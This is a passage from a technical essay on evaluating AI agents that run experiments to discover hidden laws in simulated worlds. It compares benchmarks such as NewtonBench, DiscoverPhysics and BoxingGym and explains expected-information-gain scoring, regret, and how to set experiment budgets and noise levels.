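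The patience experiment suggests one reason. Error was measured on a scale where 0 is as good as always guessing the average, and lower is better. With context, GPT-4o's error rose from 0.32 to 0.87 over ten experiments. Without context, it rose from 0.96 to 1.04. Background knowledge gave the model a much better first guess, but it lost most of that advantage as results came in. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the model reading too much into a few observations. In other cases, they saw models start with a strong assumption, such as that a signal fades symmetrically around the centre of the map, and keep it after the results contradicted it.

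The strongest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may handle background knowledge better. Anyone running an evaluation can check this with little extra work by including both conditions.

### Removing part of a real model

A builder can also delete part of a working scientific model. SciGym does this with biological networks, and the agent has to recover the missing reactions. Suppose that in a small network, substance A turns into B, and B turns into C. The builder has deleted a reaction that turns C back into A. An agent that adds C and sees the level of A rise has good evidence for the missing reaction.

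This keeps the science realistic, because the rest of the network still behaves as biologists think it does, and an agent can use its knowledge of biology to decide where to look. But if the network comes from a published study, a model may remember the complete version and fill the gap without any experiments. A no-data test like Zheng and colleagues' would show how often this happens.

Auto-Bench (2025) hides a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and the agent has to discover it by intervening on the variables. Recall is less of a concern because there is no equation to recognise, but the agent also doesn't have to work out the form of a law.

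### Whether the agent must find the relevant variables

A remedy that prevents recall can still leave the agent with a fairly narrow task. In real research, scientists often don't know which quantities matter, and finding the right one can be most of the discovery. The benchmarks differ a great deal in how much of this work they leave to the agent.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must find |
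|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | All the inputs of the law, with their names | The formula, and whether any input has no effect |
| DiscoverPhysics | Controls for its own particles | The force law, and any hidden particles, types, drifts or dimensions |
| PhysGym | All the inputs, with or without their meanings | The formula |
| SciGym | The rest of the network | The missing reactions |

Wiemann and colleagues also make this comparison and say that NewtonBench and PhysGym largely give away the structure of the problem. They are right about the variables, but they go too far in saying that NewtonBench only shifts the parameters of known laws and keeps their general form, since replacing m₁m₂ with m₁ + m₂ changes the form.

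An agent given a list of inputs must still work out which ones matter if the list includes irrelevant ones. In one of the altered gravitational laws, the force depends on the first mass and the distance but not on the second mass. Murphy tested agents on ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions with seven inputs each, including temperature and acidity. In one reaction, only the amounts of enzyme and starting material affect the speed. One agent submitted a formula containing all seven inputs, some of them raised to powers very close to zero. The formula predicted the speed well, but a reader would not have learned from it which inputs mattered.

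The task is much harder when a variable isn't on any list, as in the Oscillator world. An agent can choose when to take its readings, but it isn't told that the force itself changes with time. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that its probes sped up and slowed down, took readings over a much longer period and had the right law after four rounds. In another, it guessed from the early readings that the force was a 1/r attraction that didn't change with time. It then took readings over shorter and shorter periods, in which the strength hardly changes, and confidently submitted the wrong law. It had the same controls in both runs, but failed in the second because its first guess gave it no reason to look at longer times.

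DiscoverPhysics is therefore the best of these benchmarks for testing whether an agent can work out what matters. NewtonBench and PhysGym are better for the narrower question of whether it can find a formula once it knows which variables are involved. Their results are also easier to interpret, because an agent can't fail by overlooking a hidden particle.

### Do altered worlds punish good scientific judgement?

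One reasonable objection to worlds with altered laws is that they may favour agents with worse scientific judgement. A physicist who expects gravity to follow an inverse-square law is using centuries of evidence, and an agent marked down for sharing this expectation would usually be right about the real world. Some altered laws are also very strange, such as several of NewtonBench's versions of radioactive decay, in which the number of atoms grows with time. Zheng and colleagues accept that some of their laws are physically implausible and describe them as stress tests of reasoning.

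One reply is that an agent has not understood the task if it ignores the warning it gets at the start. Zheng and colleagues and Wiemann and colleagues both tell the agent that the laws of physics may differ from those in our universe.

A sound expectation should give way quickly to evidence. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a force follows an inverse-square law and gives a 1% chance to an exponent of 1.5. It doubles the distance and measures how many times weaker the force becomes, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3. The first law predicts 4 and the second predicts 2.83. A reading of 2.8 is four standard deviations from the first prediction and almost exactly on the second, so it is about 3,000 times more likely under the second law. After this one measurement, the agent should be about 97% sure that the exponent is 1.5. GPT-4.1's answer on gravity contradicted the noise-free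 readings it had, so its failure there does not show that good judgement was punished.

This reply works only for beliefs that the agent tests. Scientists save a great deal of effort by not testing what they have good reason to believe, such as that two bodies pull on each other equally hard. An agent that skips this check in a real laboratory can run a more useful experiment instead, but in a world with separate source and response charges it may never discover its mistake. When the budget is small, altered worlds do reward an agent for distrusting well-established physics. They can show whether an agent revises its beliefs, but not whether it uses true beliefs well.

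Evaluators can deal with this by hiding some ordinary laws among the altered ones and giving the same warning for all of them. DiscoverPhysics includes one world with a plain inverse-square attraction. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 struggled more than the other models on that world, though they did well on the Oscillator world, which most models found the hardest. Wiemann and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps strong models that expect strange physics overlook the ordinary explanation, but a single world is too little evidence to tell.

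## Scoring how informative an experiment was

NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics grade what the agent concludes, so an agent that wastes half its experiments can get the same mark as one that wastes none. BoxingGym grades the experiments, the agent's predictions, and how well the agent explains its findings to another model.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote each of BoxingGym's ten environments as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random draws. Each program has a *prior*, p(θ), which gives the probability of every possible value of the hidden quantities θ before the agent runs any experiments. Its simulator, p(y | θ, d), gives the probability of each result y for a given θ and experiment d. An evaluator can use both to calculate how much any experiment should narrow down θ, including experiments the agent never ran.

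| Environment | One experiment | Hidden quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Signal sources | Measure the signal at a point | Positions of three sources |
| Delayed rewards | Offer a person less money now or more later | The person's patience and consistency |
| Infection | Count the infected at a chosen time | Infection rate |
| Exam answers | See whether one student got one question right | Students' abilities and the properties of the questions |
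| Dugong growth | Measure a sea cow of a chosen age | Shape of the growth curve |
| Peregrine numbers | Count falcons at a chosen time | Shape of the population curve |
| Survival after mastectomy | Check whether one patient is alive | Death rate and the effect of metastasis |
| Predators and prey | Count both species at a chosen time | Rates of growth, predation and death |
| Emotions | Show a person the outcome of a gamble and ask how the player feels | Weights of winning and of surprise |
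| Moral dilemmas | Ask whom a driverless car should save | Weights of age, species and other traits |

In the signal environment, the agent knows that there are three sources on a plane but not where they are. It picks a point and gets back

signal = b + Σ α / (m + distance²) + noise

where the sum runs over the three sources, b is the background level, α is the strength of a source, and m limits how high the signal can go right next to one. Suppose that b = 0.1, α = 1 and m = 0.01, and that only one source is near enough to matter. Ignoring noise, a probe three units from it reads 0.2, a probe one unit away reads 1.1, and a probe a tenth of a unit away reads 50. A low reading rules out sources nearby, and a high one pins a source down closely.

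The delayed-reward environment simulates a person who discounts money they have to wait for. A reward R that arrives in D days is worth R / (1 + kD) to them today, where k is hidden and a higher k means less patience. A second hidden number sets how reliably they pick the option they value more. Under the prior, k is equally likely to be above or below about 0.014. Someone with that k values $100 in 70 days at about $50 today, so offering a choice between those two sums divides the possible people almost evenly. Offering $1 today or $100 tomorrow would reveal very little, because practically everyone would wait.

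### Entropy and expected information gain

To put a number on this difference, an evaluator needs a measure of uncertainty. *Entropy*, written H, is the usual one:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possibilities, and p is the probability of each. Four equally likely laws have an entropy of 2 bits, two equally likely laws have 1 bit, and a law known for certain has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.)

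The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a design is the average amount by which its result will reduce this entropy:

EIG(d) = E over p(y | d) of [ H[p(θ)] − H[p(θ | y, d)] ]

Here p(θ | y, d) is the *posterior*, the updated probabilities of θ after the result y. E is the average over the results that design d might produce, weighted by their probabilities p(y | d). The average is needed because the agent must choose the design before it sees the result. Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956. According to *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), it is now the dominant criterion for adaptive experiments in many fields, particularly the behavioural sciences.

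Suppose a world's hidden law is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and each experiment returns yes or no. If A and B predict yes for an experiment while C and D predict no, either answer leaves two possible laws. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, so the expected information gain (EIG) is 1 bit.

If only A predicts yes, the agent has a 1 in 4 chance of a yes, which identifies A as the true law, and a 3 in 4 chance of a no, which leaves three laws. Three equally likely laws have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits and the EIG is 0.81 bits. Trying to confirm a favourite law this way is less efficient than running an experiment that splits the four laws evenly. If all four laws predict yes, the agent learns nothing and the EIG is 0.

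Now suppose that the world flips 10% of its answers at random. After a yes from the even split, A and B each have a probability of 45%, and C and D each have 5%. A quick way to calculate the EIG here is to take the entropy of the answer and subtract the entropy it would have if the agent already knew the law. The answer to the even split has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent knew the law, the random flips would still leave 0.47 bits of entropy, so the EIG is 0.53 bits. When only A predicts yes, the chance of a yes is 30%, so the answer has an entropy of 0.88 bits and the EIG is 0.41 bits.

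*Regret* is the gap between the EIG of the best available design and that of the design the agent chose.

| Design | EIG without noise | Regret | EIG with 10% flips | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laws predict yes, two predict no | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| One law predicts yes, three predict no | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| All four predict yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |

By the same calculation, the choice between $50 today and $100 in 70 days has an EIG of about 0.9 bits, and the choice between $1 today and $100 tomorrow has almost none.

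After each result, the evaluator has to replace the prior with the posterior before scoring the next experiment. Suppose the agent runs the even split, gets a noisy yes, and then runs the same experiment again. The repeat has an EIG of 0.21 bits, whereas a design that separates A and C from B and D has an EIG of 0.53 bits, so the repeat has a regret of 0.32 bits. An evaluator who kept using the original prior would give the repeat a regret of zero, so an agent could get a perfect score by running one good experiment ten times.

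### Estimating EIG by simulation

Four laws are easy to list, but the positions of three sources are not. Gandhi and colleagues therefore estimate EIG with a *nested Monte Carlo* method, which replaces exact sums with averages over random draws:

EIG(d) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log [ p(yₙ | θₙ,₀, d) / ( (1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θₙ,ₘ, d) ) ]

The computer draws one set of hidden quantities, θₙ,₀, from the prior and simulates a result, yₙ. The top of the fraction is the probability of that result under the quantities that produced it. The computer then draws M other sets, θₙ,₁ to θₙ,ₘ, and the bottom of the fraction is the average probability of the same result under those. If the result is much more likely under the quantities that produced it than under the other sets, the fraction is large and the experiment was informative. The computer repeats this N times and averages the logarithms of the fractions.

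With four laws and no noise, the even split always gives a fraction of 1 / 0.5 = 2, whose logarithm is 1 bit. The design that singles out A gives 1 / 0.25 = 4 (2 bits) a quarter of the time and 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 (0.42 bits) otherwise. Its average is 0.81 bits.

The estimate is reliable only if M is large. In the noisy version of the even split, setting M to 1 gives an average estimate of 1.27 bits, although the true value is 0.53 and a yes/no answer can carry at most 1 bit. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, explains that the estimator is biased for any finite M and that the computation it requires grows with N × M. It recommends making M roughly proportional to the square root of N. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, scoring a single design takes a million probability calculations.

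When an experiment has only a few possible results, the evaluator can go through them one by one and avoid the nesting. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey et al., 2026) does this for the yes/no questions in 20 Questions. It would also work for BoxingGym's environments on delayed rewards, exam answers and patient survival.

### BoxingGym's results from 2025

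Gandhi and colleagues gave six models ten experiments per run, with five runs in each environment. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and large and small versions of both Qwen2.5 and OpenThinker, which was trained to reason about mathematics and code. BoxingGym calculates regret against the highest expected information gain (EIG) among 100 randomly chosen designs.

GPT-4o had the lowest regret and also predicted well in several environments. The larger Qwen2.5 predicted well in some environments too, but had higher regret. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that models that predict well don't necessarily design good experiments. Their paper shows the regrets only as a bar chart, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

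An agent can predict well after poor experiments if it started with a good guess. It can also predict badly after experiments with low regret, because regret measures what a perfect reasoner could learn from the data, not what the agent learned. In the infection environment, for example, GPT-4o's error in predicting the number of infected people fell from 0.54 to −1.06 over ten experiments (0 is as good as always guessing the average). In separate runs where its goal was to estimate the infection rate, its error rose from 0.13 to 1.64, although the last figure is very uncertain. The infection rate is the only hidden quantity in this environment, so data that allows accurate predictions should also be enough to estimate it. If GPT-4o ran similar experiments in both cases, the problem was with its inference.

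These results are dated because the six models are old and Gandhi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), or 1,024 for the OpenThinker models, which left little room to plan an experiment. In 2026, Murphy ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on seven of the environments. He reported prediction errors but not regret, partly to keep the results comparable with those from his other benchmarks.

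### Is the best of 100 random designs good enough?

A random sample can easily miss the best design. In the signal environment, the most useful place for a late probe might be a patch that covers a thousandth of the plane, and a hundred random points have only about a 10% chance of hitting it. If they all miss, an agent that worked out where to probe would beat the best design in the sample and get a negative regret, while an agent that probed somewhere mediocre would get a regret near zero.

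Noise in the estimates causes the opposite error. If 100 designs were equally good and each EIG estimate had a typical error of 0.05 bits, the highest estimate would be about 0.13 bits too high on average, so even a perfect agent would appear to have some regret. Evaluators can fix this with little extra computation by re-estimating the top-scoring design's EIG with fresh random draws.

Rainforth and colleagues describe better search methods, which take more work. These start from a design and repeatedly adjust it to raise a *lower bound* on the EIG, a value that the true EIG cannot fall below. Adding an upper bound gives a range that contains the true EIG, so an evaluator can see whether a small regret is real. The methods need designs that can vary smoothly, such as positions or times.

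When there are only a few possible designs, the evaluator can score them all. BoxingGym's default exam environment has six students and six questions, which makes 36 possible experiments. Scoring all 36 takes less work than scoring 100 random ones and guarantees that the best one is included.

### When the agent doesn't know the kind of law

A more serious problem is that the evaluator calculates expected information gain (EIG) with the correct family of models, which the agent may not know. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that EIG depends on having the right model, but reply that BoxingGym's evaluator has it because the same model generates the data. The EIG is therefore correct for an agent that knows the form of the law and lacks only its parameter values, but an agent that has to discover the form needs different experiments.

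Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line, where the most informative measurements are always at the ends of the range. Suppose the hidden law is y = bx, x can be anything from 0 to 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The prior for b is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent measures at x = 10 and gets 12. For someone who knows that the law is a straight line through zero, measuring at 10 again has an EIG of 0.50 bits, compared with 0.16 bits for measuring at 5.

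But an agent that doesn't know this should measure at x = 5. The curve y = cx² fits a reading of 12 at x = 10 just as well as the line does, and another measurement there would not distinguish them. At x = 5, the line predicts 6 and the curve predicts 3, a gap of three times the noise. BoxingGym's method would give the agent a regret of 0.34 bits for making this sensible check.

One fix is to treat the form of the law as unknown too. EIG allows this because θ can stand for almost anything the evaluator wants the agent to learn about. If the line and the curve are equally likely, measuring at 5 is expected to give about 0.7 bits of information on which one is right, and measuring at 10 is expected to give none. Murphy's agent chooses experiments using an approximation of this kind of EIG.

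Murphy also tried this in the signal environment, with the number of sources unknown. The agent's experiments led it to the correct number, three, but its predictions were no better than after random experiments. When he extended the measure to include the sources' positions, the agent clustered its probes around one suspected source and did worse than with random experiments. He estimated EIG roughly, from how much predictions varied, so exact EIG might have done better. Still, an evaluator should check that low regret leads to better final answers in a given world before treating it as a sign of skill there.

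*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes two other measures for cases where the model may be wrong. Expected General Information Gain measures how robust an experiment is to errors in the model, and Expected Discriminatory Information measures how well the experiment can detect such errors. The check at x = 5 should score well on the second measure. The paper demonstrates both measures on a model of a weight on a spring and a model of an F-16 aircraft.

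*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes how beliefs are updated so that the calculation relies less on the assumed model. Its designs did about as well as standard ones when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for designs that perform well in the worst case. It picks a probability distribution over designs instead of a single design, partly because estimates of EIG are noisy and biased.

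Researchers developed these methods for choosing experiments, and using them to grade an agent is a new application. An odd result might give an agent the idea for a law that nobody had listed, and the methods can't value that in advance because they calculate over a fixed list of laws.

### Experiments that pay off later

BoxingGym calculates regret one experiment at a time, so it ignores how one experiment can make a later one more informative. Suppose a hidden law makes a reading either rise or fall, with equal probability, and the meter has an even chance of being wired backwards. Testing the meter on a known sample reveals nothing about the law. Measuring the unknown sample doesn't either, because a rising reading could be due to the law or to a backwards meter. But an agent that does both learns the law. If the evaluator counts only information about the law, either experiment has an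 EIG of 0 when run first. If some other experiment offers 0.1 bits immediately, an agent that sensibly starts with the meter gets a regret of 0.1.

*Step-DAD* (2025) makes the same criticism of choosing experiments one at a time. The usual fix is to consider the total EIG of a sequence, which is the sum of the EIGs at each step, averaged over the possible results. Finding the best sequence directly takes a lot of computation. Rainforth and colleagues describe deep adaptive design, which trains a neural network in advance on simulated experiments and then uses it to choose each design based on the results so far. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also maximises information over the full sequence.

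An evaluator could measure regret against such a network instead of against the best single step. Rainforth and colleagues report that these networks chose significantly better designs than one-step methods did. They attribute this partly to planning ahead and partly to avoiding the errors that one-step methods make when they approximate the posterior, so looking only one step ahead may worsen designs less than the comparison suggests.

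There is also a simpler score, available because the evaluator knows the hidden law. At the end of a run, the evaluator can take all the results and compare their probability under the true law with their average probability under the prior:

information in the run = log₂ [ p(all results | true θ, designs) / p(all results | designs) ]

In the four-law world without noise, an agent gains 2 bits by running two experiments, each of which splits the remaining laws evenly. In the world with the doubtful meter, the agent gets full credit for its two experiments in either order. Averaged over many runs, this score equals the total EIG. An agent can get lucky in a single run, so the evaluator needs a good number of runs.

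### Whose uncertainty counts

So far, all the calculations have used the evaluator's probabilities, but an agent may have good reasons to consider other hypotheses. Suppose the agent in the four-law world also considers a fifth law, E, and thinks all five are equally likely. It runs an experiment on which A, B, C and D all predict yes and E predicts no. Under the evaluator's probabilities, the EIG is 0 and the regret is 1 bit. Under the agent's probabilities, the EIG is 0.72 bits. The best split of five laws gives 0.97 bits, so the regret is only 0.25 bits.

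Hartmann and colleagues calculate expected information gain (EIG) from the model's own beliefs. They prompt the model to list possible answers and discard any that contradict the information gathered so far. For each remaining answer, they then prompt it to estimate how likely a question is to get a yes if that answer is correct. The same procedure would work in a hidden-law world if the agent listed its candidate laws before each round.

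Comparing the two versions of regret helps an evaluator identify why an agent chose a poor experiment. High regret calculated from the agent's own beliefs suggests that it is bad at selecting experiments. If regret is low under the agent's beliefs but high under the evaluator's, the agent chose sensibly given what it believed, and its weakness is more likely to be in proposing hypotheses or drawing conclusions from earlier results.

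An agent can also hold absurd beliefs and test them efficiently, so low regret by its own standards isn't enough. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes a way to combine the two points of view. A "designer" model supplies the probabilities of the results, and a "fitted" model determines how useful each result is. In a hidden-law world, the evaluator could use the true law to generate results and the agent's candidate laws to work out what the agent should learn from them.

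Entropy would be a misleading measure of an experiment's usefulness when the agent starts out confident in a wrong law. Suppose an agent gives a wrong law a probability of 97% and the right one 3%, and an experiment moves both to 50%. The entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.19 bits to 1 bit, which counts as a loss of information even though the agent is much closer to the truth. Hartmann and colleagues mention a training method, ΔBelief-RL, that measures the change in the probability the model gives to the correct answer. By that measure the experiment was a clear success, because the probability rose from 3% to 50%. But if the correct law isn't on the agent's list of candidate laws, its probability stays at zero whatever experiment the agent runs.

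Any score based on the agent's beliefs also depends on the agent listing its candidate laws honestly and completely. A language model can list five laws because the instructions ask for them, then choose its next experiment for some other reason.

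## Setting the budget, the noise and the range of possible experiments

Regret can show that an agent chose poor experiments, but the agent may still get the right answer. An agent with hundreds of exact measurements can waste most of them and still find the law, while an agent with only two may fail however well it chooses them. To test experiment selection, the evaluator has to find settings where agents that choose well usually find the law and agents that choose carelessly usually don't.

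### How many experiments 64 laws need

Suppose that 64 laws are equally likely and each experiment returns yes or no without noise. The agent starts with 6 bits of uncertainty. An experiment that splits the remaining laws evenly gives 1 bit, so an agent that always finds such an experiment needs 6 of them. A careless agent whose experiments split the remaining laws 90 to 10 gets only 0.47 bits from each, so it needs about 13 experiments (6 / 0.47).

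The table shows how often each agent names the right law when it must guess among the laws left at the end. The careless agent separates a tenth of the remaining laws from the rest each time, rounded to a whole number and never less than one.

| Budget | Even splits | 90 to 10 splits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 11% |
| 6 | 100% | 34% |
| 8 | 100% | 52% |
| 13 | 100% | 75% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

With 3 experiments both agents nearly always fail, and with 30 both always succeed, so the evaluator can't use either budget to tell which agent chooses experiments well. The difference in success rates is largest with 6 experiments, but a good agent then fails if it makes a single mistake. A budget of about 8 allows for some error and still separates the two agents.

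This calculation greatly simplifies the problem by assuming that both agents know all 64 laws in advance and never misread a result. It also assumes that an even split is always available, which is rarely true in a real simulator. The figure of 13 is a little high because, when only a few laws are left, separating one from the rest is a more even split than 90 to 10. The careless agent in the table needs 11 experiments on average.

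Noise also increases the number of experiments an agent needs. If the world flips 10% of its answers at random, an even split gives 0.53 bits instead of 1, and even the good agent needs at least 11 experiments on average to be nearly certain. A budget of 8 would then be too small, so the evaluator has to set the budget and the noise together.

### What happened when researchers limited experiments

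NewtonBench allows up to 200 experiments, and its main results use noise-free measurements. Many of its easier laws have the form G′ × m₁ᵃ × m₂ᵇ × rᶜ, where G′, a, b and c are unknown. Taking logarithms turns each exact measurement into a linear equation, so an agent that recognises this form can find all four unknowns from four measurements at almost any settings and hardly needs to choose its experiments.

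Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, reduced the number of measurements GPT-4.1 took on NewtonBench without lowering its success rate. Working alone with a Python interpreter, the model took an average of 43 measurements per task on medium-difficulty laws and found the right form in 38% of runs. When the model proposed laws and a program chose the measurements, it took about nine measurements per task and succeeded in 43% of runs. The program also gave the model automatic power-law fits, so the reduction wasn't necessarily due to better experiments.

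Their comparison of ways to choose measurements is more relevant here. After the same few planned probes, two versions of the program measured where the proposed laws disagreed most, and a third measured at random. With GPT-4.1 and the interpreter, the first two each found 10 of 24 laws and the random version found 11. The random version made larger prediction errors, and 24 runs are too few to show that the methods are equally good. But there is little sign that careful selection helped the model find the law. The later paper *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) still uses these easy conditions, running NewtonBench without noise.

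DiscoverPhysics limits the number of rounds, and Wiemann and colleagues tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations and more accurate predictions than Claude Opus 4.7 at 2, 4 and 8 rounds. Beyond a budget of 4 rounds, GPT-5.5's pass rate and explanation score did not improve significantly, but its predictions kept getting more accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on all three measures with every increase, and at 16 rounds it had the higher pass rate and explanation score, so the ranking of the two models' explanations depended on the budget.

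Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then adjusts the numbers in it. That fits the pattern, but the models also ran at different default reasoning settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Claude Opus 4.7.

An evaluator should also set and report separate limits on rounds and measurements, because the number of rounds determines how much an agent can adapt. Taking 200 measurements in one round tests whether the agent can plan everything in advance, whereas spreading them over 200 rounds lets it respond to every result.

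### Budgets that agents don't use

*Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) simulates pairs of stars orbiting each other. The agent chooses when to observe the stars' positions and can make up to 100 observations, with at most ten per request. The observations are exact, and the agent can go back to earlier times. It then answers a question about the system, such as the mass of the larger star. A few of the simulations add drag or alter the law of gravity.

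| Model | Score with a budget of 100 | Observations used | Score with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 49% | 33 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 24 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 12 | 36% |

The budget reduced every model's score, even though the marking was more lenient. With all the data, an answer had to be within 5% of the truth, but with the budget it could be off by 5% to 70%, depending on the task.

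These are old models, but any evaluator could run into the problem shown in the third column. The agents left most of their budget unused, usually because they stopped once they had a plausible answer. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 would probably have changed nothing. An evaluator who reports only the limit can easily mistake an agent that stops too early for one that ran out of experiments.

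In the same simulated world, the same budget can be generous for one question and tight for another. To find how long an orbit takes, 100 evenly spaced observations are plenty. Finding the closest approach of two stars on a very elongated orbit is much harder, because they spend only 0.2% of the time within 5% of that distance. Observations spaced 1% of the simulation apart have only about a one in five chance of landing in that window, and they gave an error of about 70%. An expert who first sampled broadly and then concentrated on the promising stretches got within 2% using 50 observations. The second question therefore tests how well an agent chooses its observations, which the first mostly doesn't.

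### How noise makes the choice matter

In the invented world where the pull is 12q / d^1.5, readings at distances 1 and 2 fit both a power law and an exponential. Without noise, a third reading at almost any other distance would show which is right. Noise makes the choice of distance and source strength matter much more. At d = 2.1 with a weak source (q = 1), the two formulas predict 3.94 and 3.82. With a noise of 0.3, the agent would have to average nearly 60 readings there for the gap to be three times the noise in their average. At d = 4 with the source at full strength, the gap is 16 times the noise in a single reading, so one reading is enough.

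Too much noise hides the law whichever experiments the agent runs, and how much is too much depends on the world. Wiemann and colleagues normally add noise equal to 5% of the variation in the particles' paths, but they also tested higher levels in two worlds. Explanation scores collapsed above 20% noise in the Yukawa world, where the force fades exponentially with distance. Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the law well at 50% noise in the Ether world, where everything drifts in one direction.

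They attribute the difference to the number of particles, which is 2 in the Yukawa world and 26 in the Ether world. Averaging a shared drift over 26 particles cuts the noise by a factor of about five. Claude Opus 4.7 also noticed the noise in the Ether world and designed experiments to reduce its effect, a skill an evaluator would want to test.

Zheng and colleagues tested noise in NewtonBench with one model, GPT-5-mini. The smallest noise level, 0.0001, reduced its accuracy by 13–15%, and accuracy kept falling as the noise rose to 0.1. The model's formulas still predicted about as well, so the noise mostly affected whether it found the right form. Wiemann and colleagues say that minimal noise halved performance, which overstates the published figure.

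This is weak evidence about experiment selection. If the noise is a fraction of each reading, 0.0001 is a hundredth of one percent, which hides very little of what an experiment would reveal. The model may instead have rejected correct formulas because they didn't match every digit, which would be a failure of inference. Access to Python didn't make it more robust.

### Paying for better measurements

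*MaD Physics*, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, makes the agent trade the quality of its measurements against their quantity. The agent chooses what to observe, when, and how precisely, but it can't change the system.

| Quality | Cost | Noise | Readings for a budget of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.01 | 40 |
| High | 10 | 0.001 | 20 |

Low-quality readings use little of the budget and can follow an object's rough path, but they are poor at separating two laws whose predictions differ by 0.02. One medium reading can usually separate them. Averaging low-quality readings doesn't help much. Even if the agent could repeat a low-quality reading of the same moment, it would need 100 of them, the whole budget, to match one medium reading, which uses 5 units.

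The three kinds of world simulate moving bodies, a swirling fluid and a pair of quantum particles. Each has a version with normal physics and several with altered physics, such as gravity that weakens as 1/r. The first two kinds have a budget of 200. Measuring a quantum particle disturbs it, so in that world the agent gets five attempts from the same starting point, with a budget of 30 for each. Afterwards the agent predicts the system's state at times later than any it could observe.

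The world of moving bodies appears to have been too hard for the four Gemini models tested. Its error score is a fraction of the diagonal of the box containing the bodies. If the bodies were spread evenly, an agent that always guessed the centre of the box would score between 0.2 and 0.3. The best result with normal physics was 0.29, from Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.93 with the basic prompt because it predicted positions outside the box.

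Better experiments might not have improved the agents' predictions. The bodies attract each other and bounce, so small errors can grow quickly, and even an agent with the right law might not be able to predict where the bodies end up. The agents stated the 1/r law correctly, but their predictions in that world were still poor.

The fluid world gave more useful results. A longer prompt told the agent to list its hypotheses and choose the observation with the most expected information per unit of budget. With this prompt, Gemini 3 Flash made smaller errors in five of the six versions, and in one of them the error fell from 0.79 to 0.19. This suggests that planning matters in the fluid world, although the prompt also told the agent how to update its beliefs, and each version had only three starting points.

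### How much freedom to give the agent

A fixed menu of experiments lets the evaluator calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of every option and identify the best one. But it also gives the agent ideas it would otherwise have to come up with itself. For example, listing "measure after 500 seconds" hints that something might happen after 500 seconds. In the Oscillator world of DiscoverPhysics, most of the difficulty was in thinking to look that far ahead.

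The menu of possible experiments also has to be much longer than the budget. An agent that can run eight experiments from a menu of ten will run nearly all of them, however badly it chooses.

The limits on each setting also affect what an agent can detect. Suppose a force has an extra factor of e^(−r/10), where r is distance. Between r = 0 and r = 1, this factor falls only from 1 to 0.90, a change that 5% noise could easily obscure. At r = 20, it is 0.14. If the agent can't place a probe beyond r = 1, it may never find the factor, and its failure would not be evidence of how well it chose its experiments.

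Of these benchmarks, DiscoverPhysics gives the agent the most freedom. The agent can design experiments that nobody listed, such as placing two probes far from everything else to see whether they affect each other. But it can only combine the controls it has and can't build a new instrument, as a scientist could.

Running both versions of a world would help show where an agent is weak. If it does well with a menu that includes the best experiments but badly when it has to write its own, its main weakness is probably in thinking of experiments rather than recognising good ones.

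### Choosing the settings from pilot runs

No formula gives the right settings for a new world, but an evaluator can find reasonable ones with a modest number of pilot runs.

1. Write two simple programs that analyse data in the same way and know the possible laws. One picks experiments at random and the other picks those with the highest EIG. Run both at several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16.
2. Check that the careful program can succeed at all. If it fails even with a large budget, reduce the noise, widen the range of designs or ask an easier question. In a world like the moving bodies of *MaD Physics*, also check whether the true law itself can predict the held-out cases from a realistic starting measurement.
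3. Choose the budget with the widest gap. If the careful program passes 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the time at those four budgets, and the random one passes 5%, 15%, 35% and 85%, the best choice is 8. Add a few experiments if the agent also has to discover what kind of law it is looking for.
4. If the random program does nearly as well at every budget, raise the noise until a typical experiment can no longer separate the main rival laws but a good one still can. Then repeat the earlier steps, because the budget will probably need to change.
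5. Set the pass mark between the two programs' results. Koblischke and colleagues based theirs on an expert's analysis of 100 evenly spaced observations, which makes most tasks achievable but lets an agent pass many of them without planning. For the closest approach of the two stars, a pass mark of 10% error would fail even spacing and still be well within reach of the expert's plan.
6. Try two or three language models of different strengths and record how much of the budget they spend. If they all stop early, a smaller budget will test them just as well and cost less. If they all fail where the careful program succeeds, give them the list of possible laws and see whether that fixes it.
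7. Fix the settings before the main runs and use new worlds for those runs. Test at least two budgets, since the ranking of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 depended on how many rounds they had.

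## Scoring what the agent concluded

After its experiments, an agent may submit predictions, a formula, a causal diagram or a written explanation. Evaluators can grade any of these, but every grading method passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones.

### Predicting held-out cases

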